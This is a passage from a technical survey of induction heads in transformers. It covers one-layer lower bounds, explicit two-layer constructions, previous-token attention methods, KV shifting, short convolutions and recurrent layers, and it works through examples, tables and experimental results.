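$$\max\{d, H, P\} \ge \text{split-VC}(f)^{\Omega(1)},$$

so at least one of the three must grow as some fixed power of the split-VC dimension, even if the layer computes with exact real numbers.

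The proof starts with the same division into sums as the communication proof. In each head, the tokens that serve as parameters contribute $d$ numbers to the numerator and one to the denominator, for a total of $H(d+1)$ real numbers across the heads. The proof then counts the arithmetic steps that the layer performs on these numbers, rather than the bits in them. A function with few parameters and few steps has a small VC dimension, even if each parameter has infinitely many digits, because a short calculation cannot extract many of those digits separately.

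Kozachinskiy and colleagues apply the theorem to function composition, two forms of relation composition and a search for three numbers with a given sum, but not to induction. Later, in *Indexing*, Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) still describe the one-layer result for induction as assuming limited precision. The extension to induction seems to be unpublished, but it follows from the theorem in a few lines.

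We can reuse the proof's inputs, with Bob's tokens as the input and Alice's as the parameters. Bob has $k$ places to put his question mark, and the correct answer for the $j$-th place is $f_j$. Alice can choose her bits freely, so she can give the $k$ places any labels. The split-VC dimension is therefore at least $k = (n-1)/2$. The last token is always a question mark, so it can serve as the blank token in the theorem. A single layer that does induction must then have many heads, a large dimension or a large output network, however high its precision.

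The lower bound grows more slowly when precision is unlimited. The VC bound in *Indexing* is proportional to the square of the number of parameters times the square of the number of arithmetic steps. If both are about $s$, then $s$ only has to grow as the fourth root of $n$, which is about 32 for a million tokens.

Precision does help with some other tasks. Kozachinskiy gives the example of palindromes, which read the same in both directions. For a string $a_1 \ldots a_k b_k \ldots b_1$ of bits, a single small layer can compute a number proportional to

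$$(a_1 - b_1) + 10^{-1}(a_2 - b_2) + \cdots + 10^{-k+1}(a_k - b_k),$$

which is zero exactly when the string is a palindrome. This needs about $n$ bits of precision, and a small layer with much less precision cannot do it. Comparing two strings for equality has a VC dimension of only 1, so the VC argument gives no obstacle. Induction has to be able to retrieve every one of Alice's bits, and this makes it hard at any precision.

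Much less is known about transformers with more layers. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) gave the first VC bounds for softmax transformers that have any fixed number of layers and compute with real numbers. The VC dimension is $O(n^4)$ if the weights are adjustable, and the split-VC dimension is $O(n^6)$ if the weights are fixed and the input is divided instead. For both cases, the paper also constructs transformers whose dimension is at least of order $n$.

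The first bound shows that there are functions over a six-symbol alphabet that no such transformer can compute, even though they depend only on how often each symbol occurs. The proof does not identify any of them. The second bound cannot rule out any task over a fixed alphabet $\Sigma$, because the split-VC dimension of such a task is at most $n \log|\Sigma|$, which is far below $n^6$ for long inputs. The one-layer argument for induction therefore has no counterpart here for deeper networks.

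### Looking up a numbered position

A small single layer can do a task that looks harder than induction. In index lookup, the text ends with a number $p$, and the network must output the token at position $p$. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) show in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* that one layer can do this for texts of up to $N$ tokens with width and precision $O(\log N)$.

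The construction gives each position a vector of $O(\log N)$ numbers, chosen so that different vectors are nearly at right angles. The inner product of a vector with itself is at least 3/4, and the inner product of two different vectors is at most 1/4. The key at each position is its own vector, and the query is the vector for $p$ multiplied by a number $\eta$. Position $p$ then scores at least $3\eta/4$, and every other position scores at most $\eta/4$. If $\eta = 2\ln(3N)$, which is about 16 for 1,000 tokens, at least three quarters of the attention weight falls on the token at position $p$, and a small feed-forward network can identify it.

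Dooley and colleagues need only two numbers per key. The key at position $j$ is $(j, j^2)$, and the query is $(4\gamma p, -2\gamma)$ for some large $\gamma$. The score is then

$$4\gamma p j - 2\gamma j^2 = 2\gamma p^2 - 2\gamma (j-p)^2,$$

which is highest at $j = p$.

This is consistent with the lower bounds, even though index lookup is the INDEX problem written out as a text, because Bob's information enters at a different place. In index lookup, his number is the last token, so the query depends on it. Alice doesn't know the query, so she cannot compute her weights in advance. In the induction inputs, the last token is always a question mark and Bob's information is in the middle of the text, so the query doesn't depend on it. Dooley and colleagues resolve the apparent conflict with Kozachinskiy's theorem in the same way, by noting that the theorem applies when the network produces its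 answer at a blank token.

Moving a single token is enough to make index lookup hard for one layer. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia prove that if the index comes first, followed by the bits and a blank end token, one softmax layer needs a number of parameters that grows as a power of $n$, even with infinite precision. Two layers need only a constant number of parameters. The first layer copies the index to every position, where it is compared with that position's own number, and the second layer attends to the position that matches. An induction circuit divides the work between its layers in much the same way.

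Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia also trained small models on both versions, with 8 to 64 bits and five random starts for each length. A run counted as a success only if the model reached perfect accuracy on 2,000 held-out examples. One-layer softmax models succeeded in every run when the number came last and in none when it came first. They failed even on 8-bit texts, where a statement about growth with length implies little, so the training or the chosen encoding may be partly responsible. The researchers caution that a failure to learn is not evidence of impossibility.

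### How often a small layer fails

The induction theorem concerns only the worst case, so a layer below the bound could in principle be right on almost every text people write. Several of the models that did not reach perfect accuracy at 64 bits still did better than chance.

When the bits and the position are random, as in the proof, a message half as long as Alice's string leaves an error of at least 11 percent. The minimum rises to 32 percent if the message is a tenth as long as the string and to 44 percent if it is a hundredth as long, which is little better than tossing a coin.

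These percentages assume that the match is equally likely at every position. If Bob's question mark always falls in one of the last 20 pairs, Alice needs to send only 20 bits, however long the text is. A layer with 20 of the heads described above would then answer every question correctly. How large a single layer must be in practice therefore depends on how many places the earlier copy could plausibly be and how many different tokens could plausibly follow it. A small layer that handles the common cases could predict much of an ordinary text correctly but still fail on random tokens with a distant match.

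## A two-layer construction, step by step

A network with two layers can do induction with vectors whose length does not depend on the length of the text. Rajaraman and colleagues give explicit weights for such a network, with one head in each layer and no feed-forward layers. If the alphabet has $S$ symbols, each vector has $3S + 2$ coordinates, in four blocks:

- two coordinates for position
- $S$ coordinates for the current token
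- $S$ coordinates for the previous token, all zero at first
- $S$ coordinates for the output, all zero at first

Each token has a one-hot code, which is 1 in that token's coordinate and 0 in the others. With the alphabet A, B, C, the code for B is (0, 1, 0), and the whole vector has 11 coordinates.

Rajaraman and colleagues set both position coordinates to 1, but their first layer needs only one of them. The version below uses the other to mark a start token, an extra symbol at position 0 whose remaining blocks are all zero.

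### The two heads

The first-layer head has to attend from each position $i$ to position $i-1$. It uses a relative positional encoding, a vector that the network adds to each key and that depends only on the distance between key and query. The encoding adds 0 to the first coordinate if the key is one position back and $-1$ otherwise. That coordinate starts at 1 everywhere, so the key is 1 at position $i-1$ and 0 at every other position. The query is a constant $\beta$, so position $i-1$ gets a score of $\beta$ and the others get 0. The value is the current-token block, which the head writes into the previous-token block of position $i$.

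The second-layer head uses different blocks:

- **Query:** the current-token block, times $\beta$
- **Key:** the previous-token block
- **Value:** the current-token block, which the head writes into the output block

The inner product of two one-hot codes is 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. A position therefore scores $\beta$ if the token before it equals the current token, and 0 if not. The start token always scores $\beta/2$, so it wins when there is no match. Its value is zero, so the output block stays empty and the read-out returns $\bot$. (Rajaraman and colleagues leave this case undefined.)

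For the text A B C A and a very large $\beta$, these are the complete vectors after both layers:

| Position | Token | Constant, start mark | Current token | Previous token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 1 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 1 | A | 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 2 | B | 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 3 | C | 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 4 | A | 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |

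The embedding fills the first two blocks, the first layer fills the previous-token block, and the second layer fills the output block. At position 4, the second-layer query is the code for A. The scores at positions 0 to 4 are $\beta/2$, 0, $\beta$, 0 and 0, so the head attends to position 2 and copies the code for B. At position 3, the query is the code for C. Only position 4 has C in its previous-token block, and the causal mask hides that position, so the head attends to the start token. The four outputs are $\bot$ $\bot$ $\bot$ B, as required.

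Without a start token, the first-layer head at position 1 could attend only to that position. It would copy A into position 1's previous-token block, so the final A would match positions 1 and 2 equally and the output would be half A and half B. Rajaraman and colleagues' formula for the first layer holds only after position 1, so it doesn't cover this case.

### Why the blocks are separate

If the first layer instead added the copied token to the current-token block, position 2 would hold 1 1 0. The second position of a text that began B A would hold the same values, so the order of the two tokens would be lost.

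The query would change too, because position 4 would hold 1 0 1, for A and C together. Its inner product would be 1 with each of positions 1, 2 and 3, and 2 with itself. The head would therefore attend to its own position and output a mixture of A and C, neither of which is right.

The copy doesn't need its own coordinates, as long as later matrices can separate it from the current token. Constructions that store token pairs as outer products instead use nearly perpendicular directions in a shared space.

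The second layer also has to match the block that stores the previous token and output the block that stores the current one. If the head matched the current token instead, it would attend to positions that hold an A, and their vectors contain nothing about what comes next. If it matched the previous token and also output it, it would only return A.

### How much attention leaks

With a finite $\beta$, softmax gives some weight to every visible position. If one position scores $\beta$ and $n-1$ others score 0, the first gets a weight of

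$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\beta}}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, a weight of 99 percent takes a $\beta$ of about 11.5. For a million positions it takes about 18.4.

The second layer needs a larger $\beta$, mostly because of the start token. When there is no match, the start token's score is only $\beta/2$ above the other positions' scores, so $\beta$ has to double to about 23. Leakage from the first layer raises this slightly. If the first layer puts 1 percent of its weight on wrong positions, a previous-token block can hold up to 0.01 of a wrong token. The start token's margin is then at least $0.49\beta$, and $\beta = 23.5$ is enough.

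Rajaraman and colleagues state that $O(\log n)$ bits of precision keep the error of the whole construction to $O(1/n)$. The main step is to keep many small errors from adding up to a large one. If $\beta = 2\ln n$, each wrong position gets a weight of at most $1/n^2$, and all of them together get less than $1/n$. Rounding every weight to $2\log_2 n$ binary places adds an error of at most $1/n^2$ per position, so the total rounding error is also at most $1/n$. This takes about 20 binary places for a thousand tokens and 40 for a million.

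The inputs in the one-layer lower bound use three symbols and contain exactly one match, so this network handles them with 11 dimensions. If 20 bits of precision are enough for a thousand tokens and 40 bits for a million, heads times dimension times precision in each layer grows from 220 to 440 between those lengths. The lower bound for a single layer grows a thousandfold over the same range.

### All earlier matches or only the latest

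In the earlier example A C A B D A C D C A, the C at position 9 matches the Cs at positions 2 and 7. The tokens after them, at positions 3 and 8, get the same second-layer score, so the output block holds one half for A and one half for D. This distribution of the tokens that followed earlier Cs is the conditional 1-gram, the target in Rajaraman and colleagues' theorem. Under the definition used for the one-layer lower bound, the output must be D alone.

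Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, prefer the average and criticize definitions that use only the latest occurrence. Which target predicts better depends on the text. If each token depends only on the one before it, with fixed probabilities, then every earlier match is equally good evidence. But if a letter mentions Dr Okonkwo three times and then Dr Lee once, the average gives Okonkwo a probability of three quarters after the next "Dr", while the latest match predicts Lee.

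The second layer needs a recency term in its scores to select the latest match. A simple option from Yang and colleagues' cookbook is a bias of $\pm 1/(j+1)$ for position $j$. With the minus sign, later positions score higher. The bias never varies by more than one half, so it cannot outweigh a match, which adds 1 to the score. In the example, the biases at positions 3 and 8 are $-1/4$ and $-1/9$. Their difference is about 0.14, so multiplying all scores by about 33 gives position 8 a weight of 99 percent.

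The multiplier can be much larger in long texts. If a text of 1,000 tokens ends in A A B A, the head must distinguish between neighbouring matches at positions 998 and 999, whose biases differ by about a millionth. To put 99 percent of its weight on the correct match, the B at position 999, the head needs a multiplier of about 4.6 million. The multiplier grows roughly as $n^2$, but a number of that size has only about $2\log_2 n$ binary digits, so $O(\log n)$ bits still suffice.

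### Other ways to attend to the previous token

The flat bonus in the first layer treats a position two steps back the same as one a million steps back. The required $\beta$ therefore grows with the length of the text. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a distance penalty. Their first-layer head ignores the tokens entirely, and a position $z$ steps back simply scores $-p(z-1)$ for some number $p$. The mask also hides the position itself. The previous token scores 0, the one before it $-p$, the next $-2p$ and so on, so the weight on the previous token is at least

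$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-p} + e^{-2p} + \cdots} = 1 - e^{-p}.$$

With $p = 4.6$, this is 99 percent however long the text is.

Their theorem says that a two-layer network of this kind approximates induction with an error of at most $Ce^{-p}$ at every length, where $C$ is a constant. The tokens can be any vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_L$ of length $d$, and the network's vectors have length $2d$. The target is a softmax average of the tokens $x_s$ at positions 2 to $L-1$, with scores

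$$x_L^\top W^\star x_{s-1}.$$

The matrix $W^\star$ determines how similar two tokens are, so the match need not be exact. (Position $L$ itself is not in the average. After A A, the target therefore ignores the immediate repeat, which the other definitions count.)

The second layer of the network computes a softmax of the same form, so the theorem bounds only the error from copying the previous token, not how sharply the target concentrates on exact matches. If the tokens have one-hot codes and $W^\star$ is $\beta$ times the identity matrix, $\beta$ must still grow with $\log L$ to suppress the non-matches.

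In the theorem, $C$ is an absolute constant, but it has to depend on $W^\star$ because the second layer magnifies copying errors. Suppose a text contains A A B and C A D and ends in A. With $p = 4.6$, the previous-token block at B holds about 0.9999 of an A, because both tokens before B are As, while the block at D holds only 0.99. The target gives B and D equal weight, but with $\beta = 11.5$ the network splits the weight between them about 53 to 47. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, nearly all of it would go to B. The penalty $p$ must therefore grow with $\beta$, though only logarithmically.

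Yang and colleagues use absolute positions to find the previous token. Their construction reuses the quadratic score from index lookup. Position $j$ stores $j$ and $j^2$, and position $i$ looks up $i-1$, so the score falls with the square of the distance from the previous token. They also describe a version that stores only $(-1)^i$, which is $1$ at even positions and $-1$ at odd ones. One head attends to the latest even position, another attends to the latest odd one, and a feed-forward layer keeps whichever is the previous token. This version requires hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score, with ties going to the rightmost position.

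A fourth method places the positions on a circle. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, give position $j$ the key $(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{n}, \sin\frac{2\pi j}{n})$. The query at position $i$ is the point for $i-1$. The inner product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for the previous token and lower for every other position. The next-highest scores are only about $2\pi^2/n^2$ lower, so the network has to multiply the scores by a large number.

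The table compares the multipliers that give the previous token 99 percent of the weight. The second column shows the gap, before multiplication, between the previous token's score and the score of a position $d$ steps away from it.

| Method | Shortfall in score | Multiplier, 1,000 tokens | Multiplier, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bonus (Rajaraman and colleagues) | 1 | 11.5 | 18.4 |
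| Distance penalty (Wang and colleagues) | $d$ | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Squared distance (Yang and colleagues) | $d^2$ | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Circle (Sanford and colleagues) | $1-\cos(2\pi d/n)$ | about 270,000 | about 270 billion |

The squared-distance method has a small multiplier because the large numbers are already in the positional encoding, where $j^2$ reaches a million after 1,000 tokens. The circle encoding stays between $-1$ and 1, so the large numbers have to be in the query instead. In both cases the numbers grow as $n^2$, which again takes $O(\log n)$ bits.

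### Constant width

One-hot codes require long vectors when the alphabet is large. With 50,000 tokens, each vector would have 150,002 coordinates. If the alphabet is as large as the text is long, the network's size is on the order of $n \log n$, no smaller than that of the single-layer constructions.

Sanford and colleagues avoid this drawback. For alphabets of at most $n$ symbols, their theorem gives the fixed embedding dimension mentioned earlier, with one head in each layer. The network stores each token as a number. The second layer again uses a circle, but each point encodes both a token and a position. The circle has $n|\Sigma|$ steps, where $|\Sigma|$ is the size of the alphabet, and each token gets an arc of $n$ steps. For the token with number $a$, position $i$ is at step $na + i$.

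The query uses the current token and its position, and each key uses the previous token and its own position. Matching keys are on the same arc as the query, and the most recent one is closest to it. The head therefore gives more weight to recent matches without a separate recency term.

As printed, however, the lemma for this head is flawed, because neighbouring arcs touch. For example, let $n = 10$, let A, B and C be numbered 0, 1 and 2, and let the first nine tokens be C B A A A A A A B. The query at position 9 is at step 19. The correct key, at position 3 after the earlier B, is at step 13, six steps away. But the key at position 2, after the C, is at step 22, three steps away, so the head attends to position 2 and outputs B instead of A.

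Placing the tokens $2n$ steps apart fixes this. Matching keys are then at most $n-1$ steps from the query, and all others are at least $n+1$ steps away. In the example, the correct key is still 6 steps away and the wrong one is now 13 steps away. A start token with a score between these two ranges handles the case where no key matches. The circle is twice as long, but the theorem's bounds do not change.

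The smallest gap between the correct key's score and the next highest score is on the order of $1/(n|\Sigma|)^2$, which can be as small as $1/n^4$. Sanford and colleagues prove that a gap this small is enough. If the gap is always at least one over some fixed power of $n$, multiplying the scores by a large enough factor brings softmax so close to hard attention that rounding removes the difference. This factor adds only $O(\log n)$ bits.

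The constant width also depends on allowing any function for queries, keys and values. No fixed matrix turns a token number and a position into a point on the circle, so an ordinary transformer would need feed-forward layers to compute that point, at least approximately. The one-hot network is wider but uses only matrices and softmax.

### Without positional encodings

All of these first layers use positional encodings to find the previous token. With neither positional encodings nor a causal mask, the final A in A B C A has the same query as the final A in A C B A and attends to the same keys and values, so the output is the same, although the correct answers are B and C respectively. Adding layers doesn't help, because reordering the other tokens only reorders their vectors.

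A causal mask doesn't help a single layer either, because the last position sees the whole text. A single layer without positional encodings therefore fails at induction, whatever its size. The large single layers that succeed depend on positional information.

With two layers, the mask can supply this information. Yang and colleagues note that a head can compute position numbers by attending equally to every token the mask allows. If the value is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere, the average at position $i$ is $1/(i+1)$. The same head can average the one-hot codes. Multiplying those averages by $i+1$ and subtracting the current token's code gives the number of times each symbol has occurred before position $i$.

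These counts are enough for induction, as the C at position 9 of the earlier example shows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C |
| Cs before this position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The count rises immediately after each C, so the first position with the highest count is right after the last C before the current token. That position holds the answer, D. The second-layer head can find it by adding 100 to a position's score for each C before it and subtracting 5 for each step from the start. Position 8 scores 160, position 9 scores 155 and no other position scores more than 85, so position 8 gets about 99 percent of the weight. If the current token is new, all the counts are zero and the start token scores highest.

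For longer texts, the reward for each occurrence must grow with $n$ so that it outweighs any difference in position. The scores then reach the order of $n^2$, which $O(\log n)$ bits are still enough to represent. The vectors need a coordinate for each symbol's count, and the network needs a nonlinear step between the layers to turn averages into counts. But neither head attends to the previous token, so a network may be able to do induction without a previous-token head.

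## Changes to attention that let one layer do induction

In the two-layer construction, the first layer only copies each token into the next position. A full attention layer can copy from anywhere in the text, which is far more than this step requires. Several groups have instead built the copying into the attention mechanism, usually by mixing each key with the previous one. A single layer of this kind can do induction without its size growing in proportion to the length of the text.

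This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because Sanford and colleagues assume that each key and value depends on only one token and its position. Their proof fails if a key also depends on the token's neighbour.

### Where the proof breaks

If each key also contains the previous token, neither Alice nor Bob alone can compute the weight at position 6 in their text 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?, just as in a second layer.

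All but one of Bob's tokens are 0, so Alice could compute her sums as if they were all 0 and send Bob the totals. He would then have to correct only the term at position 6, but the correction depends on the token there, which is the bit he is trying to find. If Alice sends a correction for every position where the question mark could be, her message is at least as long as her string, so there is no contradiction.

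Adding the previous token only to the queries doesn't help. The last query then depends on the final question mark and the token before it, which is Alice's last bit. Alice can still compute her sums alone, and Bob can compute his once she sends him that bit, so a layer with this change still needs $hmp = \Omega(n)$.

### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues made the first of these changes to test a hypothesis about language models. Their "smeared" key is a mixture of two ordinary keys,

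$$\tilde{k}_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $s$ is a trainable fraction between 0 and 1, with one value for each head. Suppose the text is A B C A and the last query gives a score of 1 to the key for A and 0 to the others. With smeared keys, the B at position 2 scores $1-s$ and the two As each score $s$ (if the first key has no predecessor to mix with). The head therefore favours B whenever $s$ is below one half.

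Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads cause most in-context learning, which they measured as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In standard models with at least two layers, this improvement jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models showed no such jump.

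If induction heads are the main cause of the jump in in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show the jump too, and deeper models might show it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement in deeper models should still come at the usual time. In-context learning formed in one-layer models and formed earlier than usual in deeper ones, which matched the first prediction.

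The one-layer result also weakens a rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues raise, that the jump marks when a model learns to combine layers in general, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine. However, smeared keys help any head that can use the previous token, so the experiment doesn't isolate induction. Olsson and colleagues consider it weak evidence about large models.

### Shifting keys and values

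Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, apply the same idea to values and let the weights take any size. Each head gets four trainable numbers:

$$\hat{K}_j = \alpha_1 K_j + \alpha_2 K_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{V}_j = \beta_1 V_j + \beta_2 V_{j-1}.$$

The setting for induction is $(\alpha_1, \beta_1) = (0, 1)$, with $\alpha_2 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$. Each key then comes entirely from the previous token, and each value from the token itself. For A B C A with one-hot codes and scores multiplied by $\beta$, the last position sees this:

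| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | empty | A | B | C |
| Value | A | B | C | A |
| Score for the query A | 0 | $\beta$ | 0 | 0 |

The head attends to position 2 and returns B. Its vectors have one coordinate per symbol, so three here, while the two-layer construction used 11. (Texts with no match or several matches again need extra terms.)

Xu and colleagues point out that leaving the keys unchanged and instead giving each position the value of the next token would break the causal mask, because the last position would need the value of a token that the model has yet to predict.

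Their main theorem is that a single head with vectors of length $d$ can represent an induction function exactly. The function is a version of the softmax average of Wang and colleagues, with a penalty $m$ for distance:

$$\sum_{s=2}^{L-1} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_L^\top x_{s-1}}{\tau} - m(L-s)\right) x_s.$$

A small $\tau$ makes the matching sharp, and the penalty gives recent matches more weight. The two-layer version needs vectors twice as long and has a small copying error. A shift removes this error because it copies exactly one token.

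The equality needs a small correction, because the layer averages over positions 1 to $L$ and the target covers only positions 2 to $L-1$. Masking the first and last positions makes the two equal, but the layer then leaves out immediate repeats, as Wang and colleagues' target does.

Xu and colleagues also trained models on random sequences of up to 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,000, in which a repeated token always had the same successor. The models had a hidden size (vector length) of 1,024 and about 20 million parameters, not counting embeddings. One standard layer struggled to learn the task. Two standard layers learned it perfectly, and one layer with KV shifting did so much faster. Four standard layers learned no faster than two.

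The lower bound doesn't explain why the single standard layer failed, because 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 16,384 bits, and a text of 512 tokens from this vocabulary contains at most about 6,600. Either training failed to find a solution or the feed-forward layer was too small to extract the answer.

In a second test, Xu and colleagues reduced the hidden size to 8. Two standard layers then learned very poorly, although they had twice as many parameters as the single KV-shifting layer. Xu and colleagues expected this, because each position in a standard model has to hold two tokens at once before the second layer can match them.

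KV shifting also improved full language models, raising the average score on eight benchmarks from 36.5 to 38.6 with 2.9 billion parameters and from 38.1 to 38.8 with 19 billion. Xu and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once and used private training data.

Induction may not account for these gains. In the trained 2.9-billion-parameter model, only 17 of 128 key-value pairs had the induction arrangement, with more weight on the previous token's key and the current token's value. The random starting values would have put about 32 pairs in that arrangement, so training reduced the number. A model with 32 layers can still build induction heads in the usual way.

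### Short convolutions

Both changes are examples of a short convolution, which replaces each vector with a weighted sum of itself and a few vectors before it. *Test-time regression* (2025) uses one to do induction in a layer with no parameters apart from the embeddings. The layer uses $x_{t-1}$ as the key and $x_t$ as both query and value, and it replaces softmax with linear attention, which multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the results. If the token vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the sum for A B C A is exactly the vector for B.

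This work tests layers on associative recall, which *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (2024) defines as induction with exactly one earlier match. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, trained single layers on a version with about 8,000 tokens and several queries per sequence. A standard attention layer reached 2 percent accuracy, and making it wider did not help. Adding a convolution to the keys, to the values, or to the queries, keys and values together raised accuracy to 99 percent. Adding one to the queries alone left it at 2 percent, which fits the argument that Alice can still compute her sums.

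The success with values is less obvious, because a query for A still matches the position of A, not the answer's position. At least on the inputs from the lower bound, a layer can reverse the usual roles, using values to identify the answer's position and weights to encode the answer. Each value records the previous token, and a 1 gets twice the weight of any other token. Only the position after Bob's question mark then contributes to the "previous token was ?" coordinate, and the size of its contribution shows whether the bit there is 0 or 1. The trained layers may work differently.

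Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, looked for the copying step inside trained two-layer models. Each text contained 32 pairs of a key token and a value token, followed by one of the keys as a query. They replaced the relevant key in the text, which removed the information the model needed, and then restored one internal vector to what it had been with the original text. If restoring the vector at the value token, just before the second layer, brings the answer back, the first layer must have stored the key there.

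In a standard attention model with 64 dimensions, replacing the key reduced the probability of the right answer from 99.9 to 5.5 percent, and restoring that one vector raised it back to 99.9. The Based architecture alternates linear attention with short convolutions, which do the job of the previous-token head. Its corresponding figures were 98.7, 4.1 and 98.7 percent.

### Recurrent layers

A recurrent layer reads the text one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size. The communication proof does not apply to it, because each update can mix the current token with the existing state. A simple recurrent program can do induction by keeping a table of the latest successor of each symbol. With three symbols, the table has three entries however long the text is, so the program easily handles the inputs that force a single attention layer to grow.

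Large alphabets are harder. Suppose a text lists $k$ different tokens, each followed by a random bit, and then repeats one of them. By the same pigeonhole argument as for INDEX, the state must contain all $k$ bits before the last token arrives. An attention layer with shifted keys avoids this limit by keeping a key and a value for every position.

Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a single layer of Mamba, a recurrent architecture, could learn associative recall, and that wider recurrent layers did better. The evidence conflicts on whether Mamba needs the short convolution it normally includes. Arora and colleagues found that their two-layer Mamba failed at recall without it, and that accuracy jumped when the convolution grew from one token to two. But in Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments, a single Mamba layer reached 98 percent accuracy with the convolution removed.

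Their training tasks differed, which may explain the conflict. Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that Mamba learned recall only within a narrow range of learning rates (which set the size of the training steps), so a failed run is weak evidence that an architecture cannot do the task.

### Momentum and phase-space attention

Two Qualcomm papers from 2026 describe a similar change in the language of physics. In *Momentum Attention*, Maitra calls the difference between a token's vector and the previous one its momentum, and adds a multiple $\gamma$ of it to queries and keys:

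$$\hat{q}_t = q_t + \gamma(q_t - q_{t-1}) = (1+\gamma)\,q_t - \gamma\,q_{t-1}.$$

The keys then contain the previous token, so the lower bound does not apply. Maitra and colleagues state in *Phase Space Attention* that their method avoids the bound's premise and does not refute the bound.

Maitra's argument that a single such layer can do induction has an error. It relies on the term $q_{t-1}^\top k_{j-1}$, which is large when the tokens before positions $t$ and $j$ are the same. Combined with a match between the current tokens, this term directs attention to an earlier A, whose value is A. Induction needs the term $q_t^\top k_{j-1}$, which directs attention to the token after A. The full score contains this term with a negative factor, $-\gamma(1+\gamma)$, so the query or key matrix has to reverse the sign.

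Even then, changing both queries and keys causes a problem. The table gives the reversed scores for A B C A with $\gamma = 1$, one-hot codes and no positional encodings:

| What includes momentum | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) | A (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | −2 | 2 | 2 | −5 |
| Keys only | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Queries only | −2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

When momentum is applied to both keys and queries, B ties with C, because the query also contains the preceding token and so matches that token's own position. Positional encodings can break the tie. When momentum is applied only to the keys, there is no tie and B scores highest.

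The measurements of Maitra and colleagues follow the same order. In a comparison of seven variants, single-layer accuracy was 94.9 percent with the change in the keys only, 81.1 percent with it in both keys and queries, and below chance with it in the queries only. They conclude that the keys-only version is better if the goal is accuracy on single-layer induction.

The main control in both papers is $\gamma = 0$, which gives standard attention. Maitra reports that one layer reaches 83.4 percent accuracy on associative recall with momentum and 1.2 percent, which is chance, without it. But on a version of induction with randomised offsets, Maitra and colleagues found that $\gamma = 0$ worked best at every depth they tested, with 99 percent accuracy after 500 training steps. In a 12-layer model, induction formed in all three runs with $\gamma = 0.8$ and in two of three runs without momentum.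 It took 717 steps on average with momentum and 2,700 without. Twelve standard layers can already do induction, so this result concerns the speed of training.

Maitra is the lead author of both papers, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. The notebooks accompanying *Phase Space Attention* let others inspect its numbers, but reproducing them independently would require rerunning the experiments. Okpekpe and Orvieto tested ordinary convolutions, but their results support the general pattern that changing the keys helps and changing only the queries does not.

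### When the two tokens are not adjacent

A small single layer lacks a step that joins neighbouring tokens before it averages over the text. Adding a full attention layer can supply that step, but it uses far more parameters than joining adjacent tokens requires. With 1,024 dimensions, its four matrices have about 4.2 million entries, while KV shifting adds four numbers per head.

The cheap methods work only within a fixed window. Suppose that keys and values can depend on two neighbouring tokens, but the task is to output the token two places after the match. Put a 0 after each of Bob's and Alice's tokens:

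$$e_1, 0, f_1, 0, e_2, 0, f_2, 0, \ldots, e_k, 0, f_k, 0, ?$$

Now no pair of neighbouring tokens contains one from each person, so each term of the sums again belongs to one person. The original proof then works with $n = 4k+1$, and the layer's size must again grow in proportion to the length of the text. For a wider window, the proof needs only more zeros.

In ordinary language, the distance between related words varies. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by". The model has to connect "chicken" with "John" across the verb "had", and other sentences could put more words between them. Arora and colleagues built an artificial task of this kind, in which a random grammar determines which tokens belong together.

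Standard attention solved it with the same two-step mechanism as before, storing the key at the value token and then looking it up. Mamba with 256 dimensions also learned the task without its short convolutions, giving the right answer a probability of 93.4 percent. Restoring the vector at the value token now recovered the right answer, so Mamba without the convolutions had learned to do induction in two layers.

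## Reading the weight matrices as stored token pairs

The two-layer construction with one-hot codes keeps the current token, the previous token and the output in separate blocks of coordinates. Nothing in training favors this separation, and the weight matrices of a trained network usually look like tables of unrelated numbers. Bietti and colleagues proposed reading each matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors so that one vector in a pair can be used to retrieve the other.

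### Storing and recalling a pair

The outer product $vu^\top$ of two vectors is a table whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $v_a u_b$. Multiplying this table by a vector $x$ gives $v$ times the inner product of $u$ and $x$. If $u$ has length 1, multiplying by $u$ returns $v$, and multiplying by any vector perpendicular to $u$ returns zero. An associative memory adds up many of these tables:

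$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top,$$

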